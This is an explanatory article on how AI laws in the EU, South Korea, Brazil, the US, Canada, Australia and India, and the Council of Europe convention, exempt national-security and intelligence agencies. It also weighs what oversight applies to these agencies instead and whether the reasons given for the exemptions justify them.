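# Can AI regulation constrain national intelligence agencies? National-security exemptions and the rules that apply in their place

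## What do intelligence agencies use AI for, and what would it take for a law to constrain them?

An intelligence agency is a state body that secretly collects and analyses information to protect national security. Examples are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain, which both specialise in intercepting communications, and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. During the Second World War, GCHQ's predecessor at Bletchley Park already used two early computing machines, the Bombe and Colossus, to break enemy codes. The agencies are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and, in its recent forms, can read, translate and write ordinary language.

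Legislatures have begun to regulate AI through general laws that cover many sectors at once, such as the European Union's AI Act. These laws usually exempt national security, so they often don't apply to the state bodies with some of the most intrusive uses of AI. Intelligence agencies are still subject to surveillance statutes, human-rights law, orders from their own governments, supervision by courts, and their suppliers' contract terms. Whether these rules constrain the agencies depends partly on what they do with AI, which is hard to find out, and partly on what counts as constraint.

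### From collection to report

In *AI and Expertise*, an article on the CIA's website, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin says that decision-makers delegate the gathering of information, and then its interpretation, to a service that can go where they cannot. The service recruits people who sit in on another government's deliberations, for example, and uses satellites to photograph enemy missiles. The staff reflect this division of labour. In *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (2026), Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who heads the British military's Defence Intelligence, listed linguists, imagery analysts, agent handlers, investigators and data scientists among his nearly 4,000 people.

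Intelligence agencies collect, filter, search, analyse and report information, roughly in that order. They can use AI at every step, though for different tasks.

Collection includes human sources, satellite images, intercepted messages and bulk collection, which means gathering large sets of communications or data, mostly about people not suspected of anything. AI affects collection mostly indirectly, by making recordings that no one has time to listen to worth having, because a machine can transcribe and read them. The campaign group Privacy International argues in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, published in November 2026, that AI therefore gives agencies a reason to collect still more. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the amount of data in the world would have grown anyway.

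Intelligence agencies most need help with filtering. Ross Bellaby, a scholar of intelligence ethics, wrote in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’* (2024) that agencies gather more information than they can process, and that AI lets them process it faster and in ways that were not possible before. Older filters look for a phone number or a keyword, while a language model can translate a message, identify its topic and determine whether a human should see it.

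The next step is the query, a search of data the agency already holds, for instance by a person's name or email address. With AI, the analyst can instead describe what to look for, such as every message in any language that seems to arrange a boat crossing, whether or not it contains the word "boat".

The most contested uses are in analysis. Software can map who is in contact with whom and predict where someone will go next from where they have been. Sentiment analysis estimates a writer's attitude from the text. Profiling attributes traits to people that they never disclosed. Privacy International (2025), discussing counter-terrorism, pointed out that location data or browser searches can reveal someone's religion or sexual orientation. Software can combine these methods to propose targets, ranking people by how closely they resemble those the agency already watches.

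Finally, reporting means telling a minister or commander what the agency has found. A model that summarises a thousand intercepts in one page saves a lot of time, but it also leaves material out, and the reader cannot tell from the page what is missing.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others. The best comes from New Zealand, where the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, has access to classified material. He reviewed AI use at the country's two intelligence agencies, the NZSIS (security) and the GCSB (communications), and published an unclassified summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026). He found that they used AI to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or unstructured data for a human analyst to examine. Neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on AI outputs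 to make them. He judged their approach cautious overall.

That is reassuring about New Zealand, but it is weak evidence about the NSA or GCHQ, which are far larger and operate under different rules. The summary also omits technical capabilities and operations, as Horsley's duty of secrecy requires, so outsiders learn in general terms how AI is used but little about any particular system.

The public knows how British and American intelligence agencies use AI mainly from what the agencies' own heads have said. Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, said in a lecture in May 2026 that her agency was putting frontier AI (the most capable current models) deeper into its operations to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks". ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) contains the full text. Two years earlier,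 the then heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said they used AI to summarise, generate ideas and pick out key information from large amounts of data, and that they trained it to probe their own operations for weaknesses. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* quotes their statement. Agency heads have reasons to advertise, such as recruiting staff and attracting technology companies, and few reasons to describe what went wrong, but there is little reason to doubt them on uses as ordinary as translation.

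Privacy International lists relationship mapping, movement prediction, sentiment analysis and target identification only as "likely" uses of AI by British intelligence agencies. The agencies do not have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so its researchers relied on public statements, policy documents, leaks and the wording of procurement notices. They also inferred from British police forces' use of AI that the intelligence agencies might do something similar on a larger scale, and they extrapolated from agencies abroad. The full study, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies: The Use and Regulation of AI in UK Intelligence Agencies*, describes the result as a limited glimpse that rests in part on assumptions about what the tools can do.

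An argument from capability shows what an agency could do if it bought the tool, but not how often agencies use it, with what data, or how far analysts rely on the output. Still, it would be surprising if no agency whose whole business is finding connections between people had tried it. Arguments from police forces or foreign services have the further problem that the law and the budget differ. For example, some of the group's American material concerns immigration, namely the reported use of AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. That shows what one government was willing to do with such tools, but not that a British intelligence agency does the same.

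Public sources show that intelligence agencies are eager for AI and are paying for it, but what they use it for stays secret. Privacy International notes that in July 2025 the British government allocated a further £330 million over four years to a national-security investment fund for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. It also cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report on a contract with Amazon Web Services to host data for the intelligence agencies. In the United States, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy AI faster. The NSA is reorganising around new centres, one of them for AI, and the CIA has opened an office to deal with corporate suppliers. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency could not "wait for a risk-free approach"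 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

Many of the ways intelligence agencies use AI are probably mundane. GCHQ commissioned a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, which consulted people across the British security community, companies, universities and civil society. RUSI (2020) sorted the uses into automating office processes, cyber security and support for analysts. The study predates today's language models, but its grouping is a useful reminder that some uses are ordinary office work. Using AI to route invoices, for example, raises no more questions at an intelligence agency than at a tax office.

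### Why scale matters

Analytical uses are hard to constrain because lawmakers and agencies have usually written rules for searches that can each be tied to a person and a reason. When an analyst looks up a name in a database, for example, a rule can require her to record why. A supervisor can check the reason, and an inspector can later use the log to judge whether the search was necessary and whether the intrusion was proportionate to its aim.

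Now suppose that the analyst tells a model to find everyone in the database who behaves like twenty known couriers. The log may show this as a single instruction, which an inspector would count as one query, even though the model has to examine everyone's records to carry it out. The stated reason for the search applies only to the couriers, not to the other people whose records the model examines.

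A model with a low error rate can also produce many errors when it screens a large population. In a hypothetical database of ten million people, 100 are couriers, and a model catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred will be right. The harm may be small if analysts examine each flag carefully, which takes a great deal of work, but it may be large if they simply rely on the list. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said of AI in all sectors that, because of its scale and speed, harm may reach a great many people very quickly.

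An older dispute is about whether a machine's reading counts as an intrusion. One can argue that it reduces intrusion, because people read fewer messages if software discards the irrelevant ones. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who co-wrote a 2025 study of public attitudes, disagrees at least about collection. According to Computer Weekly, she holds that taking data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automatic and nobody ever sees the data. The study found the public hesitant about national security agencies collecting data for predictive tools, and only one person in ten supported the use of such tools. Oswald and two colleagues had earlier examined the privacy intrusion that automated analysis by British security and police agencies causes (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023).

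Both sides are partly right, because automatic filtering can reduce the number of private messages officials read while machines examine far more of them. Under a rule that counts only human reading, this will count as an improvement. Profiling makes effective rules even harder to write, because the sensitive information may not exist when the data is collected. For example, a safeguard for records of people's religion doesn't cover phone location data until a model has used it to infer who goes to which place of worship.

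Privacy International says AI "may" lead agencies to use data to predict threats instead of investigating the ones they know about, an overall change it compares to moving from spearfishing to trawling. The evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Four conditions of constraint

A simple example without AI is an agency that wants to hide a microphone in someone's flat. For the law to constrain the agency, four conditions must hold. A rule must cover the conduct, for example by forbidding hidden microphones in homes without a warrant. Someone outside the agency must learn of the plan or the act, such as a judge who receives the application or an inspector who reads the files. That person or body must be able to rule on it. The agency must then obey or face a penalty, which could mean removing the microphone, destroying the recordings or compensating the person in the flat.

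Each condition can fail while the others hold. A strict ban does little if nobody outside the agency learns of the microphone. An inspector may know about it but have no power to rule it unlawful. A court may rule against the agency without changing what it does. When an AI law exempts an agency, what matters is whether another rule meets all four conditions in its place.

New Zealand's intelligence statute does not expressly mention AI. According to Horsley, an agency that wants AI to assist covert surveillance in a private place needs a warrant because the surveillance would otherwise be unlawful, but the warrant authorises the intrusion and not the use of AI as such. Testing a tool on dummy data needs no authorisation. This is a sensible reading of a law about intrusions, but it means the person issuing the warrant could approve a microphone without ruling on what a model later infers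 from the recordings.

Outside checks can come before or after an agency acts. Prior authorisation requires the agency to get approval from an independent body first. This can prevent a harm altogether, but the approving body has to rely on a forecast, usually the agency's own, of what the operation will involve. That forecast is less reliable when the operation uses a model whose behaviour surprises its own users. After-the-fact reviewers can examine real results, including errors, but by then the intrusion has already happened, and the review is only as good as the records. Horsley found guidance on AI scattered across the two agencies' document systems and some documentation that described the risks poorly. He wants an up-to-date, easy-to-find source of information for each tool. Inspectors also can't ask about systems they don't know exist, and the agencies' expert advisory group is to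 build a central register of those in use.

Checks also differ in whether they bind the agency or only offer advice that the agency or its minister can decline. This does not depend on when the check takes place. A reviewer who comes late may still be able to order an agency to delete data, and a body that an agency must consult beforehand may have no veto. Advice can work where an agency values its reputation or fears a critical report to parliament. Horsley's summary contains findings and recommendations but no orders, and the agencies told him that they were already fixing some of the gaps in their documentation. If an agency were unwilling to fix such gaps, its overseer would need binding powers to compel it.

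## What do AI laws say about intelligence agencies?

National-security exemptions in general AI laws differ in what they exclude from the law and how completely. Lawmakers can exempt a purpose, a named body or a type of system. They can also let the government choose whom to exempt, or make the law optional for national-security work.

The choice affects which uses of AI are exempt. Suppose an intelligence agency and a police force buy the same face-matching software, and the agency also uses AI to sort job applications. An exemption for national-security purposes covers the agency's face-matching but not the police force's, and probably not the agency's recruitment. An exemption for the agency as a body covers both of the agency's uses, even though any large employer might buy the same kind of recruitment software.

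### Exempting a purpose

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect over several years. Its national-security exemption, Article 2(3), has three parts. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and must not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A competence is a power to act or legislate, so this part protects the member states' authority over all of national security.

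The second part excludes systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third part deals with systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU. An EU text on EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation, says this part excludes that output when it is used exclusively for national security.

The first two parts apply whatever type of entity does the work. A private contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence agency is therefore outside the Act, just as the agency is. For the same reason, recruitment software is not outside the Act merely because an intelligence agency uses it.

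Read strictly, the word "exclusively" might keep the face-matching software inside the Act even when the intelligence agency uses it, because the police use it too. The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but are not binding by themselves, support the opposite reading. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24* begins "If, and insofar as", which suggests judging each use separately, and its opening sentence omits "exclusively". The end of the recital, which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, states more explicitly that a system sold for civilian or police purposes should fall outside the Act when someone uses it for national security.

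On that reading, the Act still covers much of a dual-use system, meaning one that serves both national security and other purposes such as policing or commerce. The company must meet the Act's requirements for the police version, and the police must meet the requirements for users. The intelligence agency may benefit indirectly, since the product it buys has gone through the testing and documentation required for sale to the police. But the Act does not control how the agency uses the product.

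The exemption also requires distinguishing national security from public security, which includes ordinary policing. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that this distinction is hard to draw in practice and that the Act risks legal uncertainty by not addressing the problem. Negotiators settled the exemption's wording only in the final stage of talks between the EU institutions. The EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law, has ruled on national security in other legislation, and those rulings could narrow the exemption further.

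South Korea's framework law on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, exempts AI systems that are developed and deployed exclusively for national defence or security and are designated by presidential decree. The exemption is in Article 4(2), according to *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American policy institute. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a lawyers' guide, describes the provision in the same way. The Act and an enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

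The words "developed and deployed" could matter a great deal because intelligence agencies increasingly buy commercial models. A company that builds a language model for the general public has not developed it exclusively for national security, so on a literal reading the Korean law would still apply to the model even when an intelligence agency uses it. The EU's recital would exempt that use. However, the ministry responsible for the Korean law uses looser wording. A translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers only to AI "used solely" for these purposes and cites the EU's exemption as a parallel.

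The draft left Article 2 of the decree to define which defence and security tasks qualify for the exemption. In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Accounts of what followed conflict. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) describes a final decree without the draft's detailed provisions, confined to matters such as starting dates and the repeal of an older regulation. If that were the whole decree, no system would yet have the designation that the exemption requires. The ministry's statement a month earlier makes it more likely that the detailed provisions survived, perhaps in a separate instrument.

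The exemption in Article 4(2) may matter less to Korean intelligence agencies than the law's definitions do. The law's duties fall on "AI business operators", which the Future of Privacy Forum reads as including government agencies only when they develop, provide or use AI in a business-related context. An agency that uses AI to search its own files is unlikely to count as doing business, so most of the duties would not apply to it even without the exemption.

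The seller of the face-matching software, by contrast, would have to manage risks and ensure human supervision when supplying the police. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests among the "high-impact" uses that trigger stricter duties. But the law bans no AI practices outright and caps fines at 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry planned to impose no fines for at least the first year. APC (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, lists the defence and security exemption among the law's most controversial features, alongside weak penalties and a lack of remedies for the people affected.

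Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, also exempts AI systems based on their purpose, but more narrowly. The Senate's text excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, and does not mention national security or intelligence.

### Naming the exempt bodies

Australia has no general AI statute, but it has a policy for the government's own use of AI, in force since September 2024 and revised in December 2025. It requires agencies to name officials accountable for their use of AI and to publish a statement describing that use. It does not apply to the defence portfolio or to the "national intelligence community", as defined in a 2018 statute. These bodies may adopt parts of the policy where doing so would not compromise national security.

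This technique is easy to apply because nobody has to judge what a system is for, and an outsider can look up which bodies are exempt. It is also broad, covering an exempt agency's recruitment software as well as its surveillance tools. But the 2018 statute counts organisations such as the federal police as part of the intelligence community only for their intelligence work, so for them the Australian exemption does depend on purpose.

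Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, would mainly have regulated companies. It excluded federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA. The cabinet could have added the heads of other departments and agencies to this list by regulation. Since the agencies were already outside the bill, the second exclusion mattered mostly to their suppliers. A company that built a model under the direction of the Communications Security Establishment would have had no duties under the bill for that work, but it would have had to comply when selling a similar model to a bank.

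### Exempting a type of system

The United States has no general federal AI law. The nearest equivalent for the government's own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep a human in charge. It does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, the legal term for a government information system used for intelligence, military or related purposes. Separate rules govern those systems. Some of the memorandum's requirements also exempt the intelligence agencies by name.

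The definition of a national security system comes from the federal statute on information security. It includes systems whose function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, code-breaking related to national security, or the command of military forces. It also includes systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll and personnel management. The hypothetical agency's recruitment software would therefore probably not count as a national security system unless it held classified information, whereas its face-matching system would.

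Each agency applies this definition to its own systems, using a checklist from the government's standards institute. This is reasonable because the agency knows its systems best, but its decision also determines whether it has to follow the memorandum, and people outside the agency will seldom see how it decided. AI makes the decision harder because an agency might use the same language model to summarise both personnel files and intercepted messages. If both tasks run on the same classified network, the whole installation is likely to count as a national security system.

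Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, also excludes national security systems. For other systems, it requires a department to assess the likely impact before the system helps make a decision about someone, publish the assessment and explain the decision to that person. As in South Korea, much intelligence work would fall outside the rule even without the exclusion, because the directive covers only administrative decisions, which are those that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. An analyst's report that two people are probably in contact is not an administrative decision, but refusing someone a visa because of that report would be. The person refused might never learn that AI had contributed to the decision.

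### Letting the government choose

India has no general AI law, but its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs the personal data that AI systems rely on. Section 17(2)(a) allows the central government to exempt any "instrumentality of the State" from the Act by notification. The permitted grounds are the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to certain related offences. Under the timetable the government set in November 2025, the Act's main duties and this exemption both start in May 2027.

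India's Act does not apply at all to a notified body's processing of personal data, so the body has no duty under the Act to protect that data against theft. The same section contains a narrower exemption for any organisation that processes data to investigate crime, which frees it from most duties but still requires it to keep the data secure. A leak from an intelligence agency's files could do more damage than one from a police detective's, so it is hard to see why the agency should be free of that requirement.

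One advantage of the Indian technique is that the government must formally name the exempt body in a notification, which gives journalists and courts something to challenge. Under the EU's purpose exemption, an agency can conclude that a system serves national security and carry on without announcing anything. The Indian notification still offers little protection in itself, because the grounds for exemption are broad and the government that decides also directs the agencies. British data-protection law has a related device, a certificate signed by a minister.

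### Making the law optional

The first binding treaty on AI is a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention would require parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, to assess the systems' risks and to offer remedies to anyone the systems harm.

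Article 3(2) provides that a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will be consistent with applicable international law, including human-rights obligations, and will respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. A government may therefore apply the convention to its intelligence agencies if it wishes, whereas Article 3(4) excludes defence from the convention's scope altogether.

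The EU text on EU Monitor does not reflect this difference and describes national-security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". The result is the same in practice if no party takes up the option, and none has said that it will. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records declarations by the EU, Norway and Ukraine, all of them about private companies or territory. In its declaration, the EU also says it will implement the convention for private actors through the AI Act, which has the exemption described above.

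Article 3(2) of the AI convention confirms that a state's existing obligations under international law still apply to its intelligence agencies, which is useful against a government that claims otherwise. But it gives a person under surveillance no new right. A state that has joined the European Convention on Human Rights must already follow it when its agencies intercept messages, with or without a treaty on AI. These existing obligations also don't include the AI convention's own duties on risk assessment.

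The convention is also not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, among them Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). At least four more parties would have to ratify the convention before it could bind anyone, and at least three of them would have to be member states, because the EU is not one.

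### The exemptions side by side

The table lists what each text exempts and who first decides whether the exemption applies. A court may later disagree, if a case ever reaches one.

| Law or policy | Wording in brief | Technique | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes | Purpose | The state or the body using the system |
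| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Parties need not apply it to national-security activities | Optional application | Each party |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | AI solely for defence or security, as a decree designates | Purpose and government decision | The president by decree, then the user |
| Brazil's AI bill (Senate text, 2024) | Systems solely for national defence | Purpose | The developer or user |
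| US memorandum M-25-21 (issued 2025) | AI in a national security system; some duties exempt intelligence agencies | Type of system, partly named body | The agency that runs the system |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (in force) | National security systems | Type of system | The department that runs the system |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (lapsed 2025) | Work under the control of the defence minister or two agency heads | Named body; cabinet could add more | Parliament, then the cabinet |
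| Australia's policy on government AI (in force) | Defence portfolio and national intelligence community | Named body | The policy, using a statutory definition |
| India's data-protection Act (main duties from May 2027) | State bodies that the government notifies | Government decision | The central government |

### Where AI laws still reach security bodies

Brazil's bill, read literally, comes closest to regulating the core work of an intelligence agency. The country's main intelligence agency, ABIN, is a civilian body, and much of its work, such as assessing domestic threats, is not national defence in the ordinary sense. Brazil's 2018 data-protection law supports this reading because its exemption lists national defence and state security separately, which suggests that the two terms differ in meaning. A court might still interpret "national defence" broadly, and the Chamber of Deputies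 could add state security to the bill's exemption.

The laws already in force mainly reach bodies that combine intelligence with other work. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does both intelligence work and criminal policing, but the statutory definition of the intelligence community includes only its "intelligence elements". The memorandum's exemptions for intelligence agencies therefore do not cover the rest of the bureau. If its agents use face-matching software to identify a bank robber, the memorandum's requirements for testing and human oversight can apply, provided the software is not part of a national security system. If the bureau's counter-intelligence staff use the same software to identify a foreign spy, it is almost certainly part of such a system, and separate national-security directives govern it instead.

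The EU's AI Act similarly divides the work of an agency with mixed roles. In several member states, a single service both gathers intelligence and investigates crimes with police powers. The Act's law enforcement rules apply to its criminal investigations unless those also serve national security, as investigations of espionage or terrorism often do. The service itself will usually be the first to decide which kind of investigation it is conducting.

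## Why do lawmakers exempt them, and do the reasons justify a full exemption?

European Union lawmakers justified the AI Act's national-security exemption in Recital 24 on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, has its own "operational needs", and already has specific national rules. Defenders of such exemptions also argue that AI laws suit products better than espionage and that rival states will not limit their own use of AI. A less flattering explanation is that governments help write the laws that would bind their own agencies.

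A reason that justifies exempting intelligence agencies from a particular law may not justify freeing them from all duties of that kind. A navy can reasonably be exempt from the inspection rules for merchant ships, but someone still has to check that its ships are seaworthy.

### Legal competence

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each of them. On this view, the EU's lawmakers exempted intelligence agencies from the AI Act because they had no power to regulate them, and a court might have struck down an Act that covered them. The treaty rule also has a democratic rationale. Voters blame their national government when it fails to stop an attack, so that government should decide what AI its intelligence agency may use.

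Critics accept the rule but dispute how far it goes. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, that a national-security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, relied on that ruling and argued that the AI Act does not regulate security policy, because it only sets minimum requirements for systems that companies sell or public bodies use. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan argued that the treaty does not require the EU to exclude national security completely, and that states must in any case respect general principles such as proportionality.

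ECNL's argument works well for commercial software but less well for an agency's core operations, because a rule that an agency must stop using a tool that fails a test affects how the agency operates. But even on the broadest reading, Article 4(2) only determines which legislature may act. A national parliament can still impose AI duties on its own agency. Danes je nov dan asked Slovenia for something close to this, a strict protocol that narrowly defines the use of AI for national security. The treaty also cannot explain the exemptions in Australia, Canada or South Korea, whose national legislatures can regulate their own agencies.

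In the United States, the dispute is between the president and Congress. Presidents have long claimed wide authority over intelligence as commander-in-chief and head of foreign relations. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration argued that this authority allowed it to intercept some communications without the court orders that a 1978 statute required. If that was right, Congress could not fully bind the NSA with an AI law either. But Congress has legislated on surveillance repeatedly since 1978, and it controls the agencies' budgets. The claim of presidential authority also doesn't explain the exemptions in memorandum M-25-21, which the president's own budget office wrote, because a president who can direct the agencies can order them to test their AI.

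### Secrecy

General AI laws work largely through disclosure. The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to register "high-risk" systems, those that lawmakers consider most likely to harm people's safety or rights. They must also document how they built and tested these systems, submit some to an outside assessor, and explain certain decisions to the people affected.

Any of these duties could expose an intelligence agency. If an agency registers a model that recognises speakers of one regional dialect on poor phone lines, anyone who reads the register can learn whom the agency listens to and how well, and those speakers will find another way to talk. The technical file might reveal a source by describing training recordings that could have come from nowhere else. Foreign spies would try to recruit the outside assessor's staff. A suspected foreign agent who received an explanation would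 learn that someone had noticed him.

Police forces face many of these serious risks too, since they run informants, tap phones and investigate terrorism. Lawmakers still kept police, border and asylum authorities subject to the AI Act and adapted their duties under it.

Most entries in the Act's register of high-risk systems are public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open, according to *Article 49* in the Commission's online edition of the Act. Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, reports in *Automating Authority* that these shorter entries need not describe the data a system uses or the logic by which it operates.

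The supervisors are data-protection authorities or equally independent bodies. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a developer's documentation and training data. They can also see the source code if other checks have not been enough and they need it to judge whether the system complies. When a police force builds its own system, *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu keeps the technical file on police premises but requires that inspectors with security clearance can see it immediately. If a police system needs an outside assessment, *Article 43* on the same site assigns it to the supervisory authority, so that no commercial assessor has to see the system.

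The police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority to identify faces in a public place in real time. In an urgent case they may start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. When they search recorded footage for a face, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to note each use in the police file and show it to the supervisors on request. They may leave out "sensitive operational data", meaning details that could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed.

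### Would the police rules work for spies?

The police rules show that lawmakers can keep information from the public without keeping it from everyone. If the model that detects a dialect were listed in a closed register, the people who speak that dialect could not read about it. New Zealand's Inspector-General likewise reported on the agencies' AI without revealing their technical capabilities. Secrecy therefore justifies closed registers, cleared inspectors and limits on what an agency must tell the people it watches, but it does not justify freeing agencies from all duties.

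Intelligence agencies still differ from police forces in that their secrets often concern methods, while police secrets mostly concern particular cases. Statewatch accepts that the police may need to keep details of an investigation secret, but argues that the public should know which methods they have. An intelligence agency usually can't reveal even that, because a method that becomes known may stop working against every target at once.

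The Commission's access to the closed register is another obstacle. A single list of the AI systems used by the intelligence agencies of 27 countries would be very valuable to a foreign spy. It might also reveal tools that came from allies, who often share secrets on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on. Separate national registers would reduce this danger, and the Act already requires operators of AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, to register it at national level.

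Police work also often ends in a trial, where a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence. People rarely find out that an intelligence agency has analysed them, so a right to complain or to receive an explanation would do little for them. This strengthens the case for an inspector who can act without a complaint.

The police rules may also be too weak to be worth copying. Statewatch calls them a "silicon curtain" of secrecy and notes that the developers of most non-biometric high-risk police systems assess their own compliance. The Act specifies no procedure or penalty if the police fail to give inspectors "immediate" access to a file. The definition of sensitive operational data is so loose that it is unclear who decides what inspectors may exchange. The inspectors also lack money. In a 2021 survey that Statewatch cites, 80 per cent of national data-protection authorities lacked the funding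 to do their job.

Most of these rules have no track record yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk police and border systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The police rules are evidence that lawmakers can write adapted duties for secretive bodies, but it is too early to tell whether those duties work.

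### A law made for products

The AI Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and its drafters modelled it on product-safety law. Article 74 extends an existing regulation on unsafe goods so that "product" includes AI systems. Under product-safety law, a manufacturer checks a product before putting it on the market, and inspectors can have it withdrawn if it proves dangerous. An intelligence agency that writes software to search its own intercepts does not put that software on the market or supply it to customers.

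More fundamentally, product-safety law is a poor fit for surveillance tools. It mainly covers whether a product works as intended without hurting anyone, but a surveillance tool may do the most harm when it works perfectly. Software that correctly identifies everyone at a demonstration would pass an accuracy test. That test cannot determine whether an agency's use of the software there is necessary and proportionate.

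However, the Act already covers more than goods on a market, since it also applies to systems that police forces build for themselves and systems that EU institutions use. ECNL describes the technical requirements as "very basic": a system should be accurate, robust and secure, and should do what its specification says. Agencies should want this too, since false alarms waste their analysts' time. ECNL adds that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat, so much dual-use software will have to meet the requirements anyway.

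The poor fit is therefore a good reason to apply only some of the Act's duties to intelligence agencies. Testing, record-keeping and human supervision make sense for an agency, but the rules for importers and distributors do not. Necessity and proportionality would still need a separate law.

### Specialised surveillance law

Many countries have a surveillance statute, which typically sets out whom an agency may target, on what grounds, with whose approval, and how long it may keep the data. Its overseers have security clearance and know the agencies. Adding a second set of rules could cause conflicts, for instance if an AI regulator wanted an agency to keep data for a model audit while a surveillance judge wanted the same data deleted. Lawmakers worried about agencies' AI might do better to amend the surveillance statute.

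This is the best argument for leaving intelligence agencies out of a general AI law altogether, but its strength depends on what the surveillance statute contains. A New Zealand warrant, for example, covers the intrusion but not the use of AI. Experts disagree about how well existing law protects people in Europe. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, said the AI Act's exemptions would change little in practice because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, was less confident, saying that oversight mostly starts after a violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

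Ekker is right that an agency exempt from one law must still obey the others. But the exemption removes rules on how an agency must test a model and what records it must keep, and a constitutional right to privacy doesn't include such rules.

Lawmakers could have made the exemption depend on equivalent protection elsewhere, as they did in the July 2026 amendment for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. That amendment lets the Commission lift particular duties in the AI Act where other EU legislation protects health, safety and fundamental rights at least as well. It also changed other parts of Article 2 but left the national-security exemption alone, so an intelligence agency remains outside the Act whether its country's surveillance law regulates AI strictly or not at all. Given Article 4(2), member states are unlikely to let the Commission judge their security laws,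 but each national parliament could apply the same test to its own country's security laws.

### Rivals that will not hold back

Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies will not wait for a European assessor before using a new model. If they can use it to find flaws in a power company's software, the defenders need it just as quickly. States also struggle to agree on mutual limits, because intelligence work is secret and none could verify that the others were complying. France's delegation made a commercial version of this argument in November 2023, warning that companies might relocate to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies.

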